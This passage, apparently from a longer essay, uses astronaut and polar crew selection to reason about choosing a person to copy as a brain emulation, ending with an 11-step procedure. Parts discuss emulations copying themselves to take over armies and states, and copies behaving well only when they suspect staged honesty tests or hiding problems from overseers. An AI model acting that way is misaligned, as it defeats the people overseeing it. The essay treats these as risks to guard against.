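Even so, it would take many runs to show that a template was safe. Suppose the 2.6% risk left after screening in the earlier invented example is the chance of a breakdown during one tour. To be 95% confident that a template's risk was lower than that, operators would need about 114 full-length runs without a breakdown. The runs would also have to differ from one another, since copies that start from the same saved version in the same surroundings might all live through almost the same year. And a trial shows only what happens within its own length. Siffre, for instance, coped with two months in a cave much better than with six.

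Somebody would experience each of those runs. In a talk summarised in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case in the debate about which software deserves moral concern, because they are so similar to humans. On that view, 114 year-long runs would be 114 years of someone's isolation. Testing the rejected candidates would be worse, because the operators would be choosing the people they thought most likely to suffer.

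What happens to the copies after the trial also matters. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But even those who think the person survives might object to deleting a trial copy, because it has a year of memories that exist nowhere else. Operators could instead store the copies or let them go on living with company.

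The first scans will probably destroy the brain. If so, candidates couldn't try emulation before volunteering, and operators could only choose among people who had already given up their bodies. Few healthy people in mid-career would apply on those terms. An emulation project might therefore have only a handful of applicants, many of them old or dying, and little room to reject suitable people by mistake.

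### One weakness in every copy

A crew of six astronauts contains six different people, whereas an emulation project might run six copies of one person. The table compares the two, again using the 2.6% risk and assuming that the different people fail independently and that the copies either all fail or all cope.

| | Six different people | Six copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who fail | 0.16 | 0.16 |
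| Chance that at least one fails | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| Chance that all six fail | about 3 in 10 billion | 2.6% |

Which group is safer depends on the job. If only one member needs to still be working at the end, the six different people are far safer. If a single failure would be a disaster, for instance because each emulation controls something dangerous, the copies are safer, because there is only one chance of having picked the wrong person.

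Copies of one person would have different experiences, so one might break down after a quarrel or bad news while the others were fine. Different people might not fail independently either, since they would all run on the same software, and one error in how it handled mood could depress all of them. Operators who wanted protection against shared failures would have to vary the emulation method as well as the people, which might be beyond an early project.

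Copies lack the mix of temperaments that let members of the South Pole crews fill different informal roles. Six copies of an organiser might all plan the same dinner, and a crew made up of copies of someone who likes to be in charge is the combination that results from isolation experiments suggest avoiding. Copies also have the same blind spots, so they may agree too readily.

Copies of one person would share a language, a nationality and a sense of humour, so they would start without the differences that usually divide crews, although copies with different jobs might later form factions. No crew has ever been made up of copies of one person, so we can't tell from the evidence on compatibility whether they would find each other good company or unbearable.

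### Why the precedent might help

Space agencies and polar programmes have more recorded experience than anyone else of choosing healthy people for isolation, and most of their crews have done their jobs. NASA's *Evidence Report* counts no behavioural emergencies in spaceflight, and no diagnosed psychiatric disorders on the Shuttle or the space station. Selection can't explain all of this success, because the astronauts also had training, doctors and a great deal of support. But an emulation project with no experience should still learn from a system that has worked this well.

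Small improvements may also be worth more for an emulation than for a crew. Even a weak test usually picks someone better than average. An astronaut who is slightly better than the alternatives makes a few missions go slightly better. If operators ran a template thousands of times, they would get the improvement in every copy. (They would get a bad choice in every copy too, but the averages favour using the test.)

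The mistakes of crew selectors are also useful. NASA went decades without keeping usable records, while the US Navy kept them from the beginning. Someone setting up a selection system for emulations could follow the Navy's example at almost no cost.

A weak test still helps if high scorers do better in the new setting, but it does harm if they do worse. High openness and ambition each predicted better results in some of the settings researchers have studied and worse results in others. An isolated, fast-running emulation is another new setting, so for most traits selectors wouldn't know whether to prefer high or low scores. Hostility and low mood before departure are the exceptions because they predicted trouble in several groups of winterers.

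### Coping is not honesty

The most serious objection to the precedent concerns what crew selectors were looking for. *NASA's Behavioral Health and Performance Services for Long Duration Human Spaceflight Missions* (Beven) lists six skills for the 2021 astronaut selection, from self-regulation to leadership and followership. They are the same six that NASA used in 2017, and they don't include honesty or the use of power. Beven and colleagues show that the 2009 and 2013 lists included conscientiousness, which is at least related to honesty, but the newer list omits it.

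NASA's psychologists may well assess honesty among the more detailed skills under each heading, which the agency keeps secret. Candidates also go through interviews and peer ratings that could expose a liar. But no published study of crews measures how well any test predicts honesty or how people use power over others.

Astronauts have little opportunity to show what they would do with unchecked power. Beven describes the space station as a "highly ground-commanded work environment". An astronaut who lied or bullied a colleague would answer to mission control, the managers who assign flights and, back on Earth, the courts. Even a spotless record is therefore weak evidence of how an astronaut would behave without that oversight.

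An emulation might escape such supervision and do more harm than a difficult astronaut, who can at worst ruin a mission. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that if emulations could run very fast and copy themselves, a single uploaded brain could become a vast population that humanity couldn't keep up with. Shulman adds that copies with identical loyalties could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force, and use that position to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

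An emulation would start with human motives and could understand what people want, which is a real advantage over a mind built from scratch. Some people hope that emulations would be safe by default, and the Foresight Institute's workshop report describes them as potentially "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". But the choice of person still matters, because dictators and fraudsters have human brains too.

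The evidence behind crew selection is also weak even for choosing crews. Pagnini and colleagues conclude that data on individual differences among astronauts are still of limited use for prediction, and that agencies designed today's selection for low Earth orbit. Current methods can't yet reliably choose a crew for Mars, so they are a doubtful basis for choosing the first mind to emulate.

A defender could accept all this and add honesty to the list of skills. Psychologists could interview people who had worked for the candidate and stage situations in which cheating looked safe. Shulman suggests staging such situations for copies, which seems easy because operators control everything a copy sees.

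Informed consent would make staged tests less revealing. A volunteer who understood the project would know that operators might stage tempting opportunities as tests, so every copy would suspect that any such opportunity was staged. Its good behaviour would then show only how it acts when it might be observed, much like an astronaut's. Operators could get a more natural result from someone who knew nothing of the plan, but that person couldn't have consented. Some people misbehave even when they suspect a test, and staged tests would still catch them.

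Coping also matters for safety. Someone who has become paranoid or desperate after years alone may be dangerous, even if the template was honest. Rejecting people who are likely to break down is therefore a small part of preventing the misuse of power. It is only a small part because a calm, cooperative person who wants to rule the world would pass every test that crew selectors have published.

### A better person or a better place

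Operators could focus on finding a tougher mind to copy or on improving the conditions its copies face. Evidence from crews leans towards improving conditions. Personality and background explained little of how well American winterers did. In a later group of 110 people at McMurdo and the South Pole, personality measures taken at the start were poor predictors of mental health at the end, while how people managed their emotions during the stay was more informative.

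NASA's *Evidence Report* lists a few sources of behavioural trouble within the astronaut, such as personality and resilience, and many more outside, including monotony, workload, food, lighting, the design of the living quarters, and support from family and the ground. It rates serious isolation as likely to cause some trouble anywhere. NASA puts the likelihood of behavioural problems during both long stays in Earth orbit and a Mars mission in its highest category, above 10% per person per year, but expects the consequences to be worse on the way to Mars.

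A Mars crew can't change its distance from Earth, so agencies have to rely heavily on selection. An emulation's setting is much easier to change, and its operators could remove many of the causes of trouble, so it would be a mistake for them to put as much emphasis on selection.

Cost may tempt an operator with a limited budget to look for someone who is content alone instead of providing company. Beven and colleagues list 48 support staff for the behavioural part of NASA's 2017 selection, which is a modest expense beside the cost of running a second emulation. An operator that found such a person would have less reason to improve the conditions, and the next emulation, perhaps a less solitary person, might have to live in them.

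Another good argument for selection has no parallel in crews. Someone might steal a copy, or a company might sell one. On its new computer, the copy would keep its template's character but lose the protection of its companions, its pauses and the staff who answered its messages. Selectors should therefore care most about traits that matter when the surroundings fail, probably honesty above all.

### A procedure the evidence would support

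Nobody has selected a mind to copy, so every conclusion below about emulations is inferred from crews or other volunteers. Some of these inferences have much better support than others.

1. Write down what the emulation will do, for how long and with whom, before looking for candidates. NASA's experts changed their ratings considerably when the mission changed. The inference is that experts can say something useful about a job that nobody has done.

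2. Build the surroundings next, with company at the same speed and a request to stop that takes effect without anyone's approval. The Skylab 4 crew recovered when mission control changed the timetable, and isolated volunteers who could leave generally did better than prisoners. That an emulation would respond in the same way is a guess, but a reasonable one if it has a human mind.

3. Recruit volunteers widely, exclude the project's staff and their relatives, and give candidates months in which to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues recommend all of this. The support comes from research ethics, and crew studies add little to it.

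4. Reject people for serious disorders, current low mood or marked hostility. Use the same interview for everyone, check the answers against medical records and relatives' accounts, and record the reason for each rejection. The Antarctic results support the criteria, and NASA's undocumented rejections show why the records matter. It's an assumption that these traits would survive the scan.

5. Don't rank the remaining candidates on openness, ambition or similar traits. Nobody knows whether high or low scorers would do better as emulations.

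6. Ask people who have worked under the candidates, or depended on them, whether they were honest and how they used their authority. Ratings by colleagues were reliable among astronauts, but nobody has shown that ratings by subordinates predict behaviour with far greater power. This may be the most important step, and it has the weakest support.

7. Have the finalists live together for several months, with dull work and delayed messages. Mars-500 suggests that a few months might be enough to reveal who is vulnerable. The trial would show how people cope with isolation at normal speed, and selectors would have to assume that this says something about isolation at high speed.

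8. Scan several people with different temperaments, and start each emulation at about human speed, in company. Linssen and Koene recommend a battery of tests immediately after the upload, before the person's goals and personality have had time to shift, though they consider even a comprehensive battery insufficient proof that the copy is accurate. As Zanichelli and colleagues report, no method yet records every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal's brain, so the comparison with the template would have to rely mainly on behaviour.

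9. Increase the speed and the length of isolation in stages, and stop when any copy asks. Keep the copies that have taken part instead of deleting them. Siffre's experience suggests that a short stay can't vouch for a longer one. No crew research bears on what operators owe to a copy, so that part is a moral judgement.

10. Schedule check-ups by the emulation's own time, and keep its counsellors separate from the people who can pause or delete it. An emulation would have even more reason than an astronaut to hide its problems from people with power over its future. Record what the selectors predicted and what happened, as the US Navy did, so that the next choice rests on more than guesses.

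11. End the isolation on the promised date and let the emulation live among other people at a slower speed, whether or not it did the job well. Every crew behind this evidence expected to go home, so the findings may not hold for a mind that doesn't.
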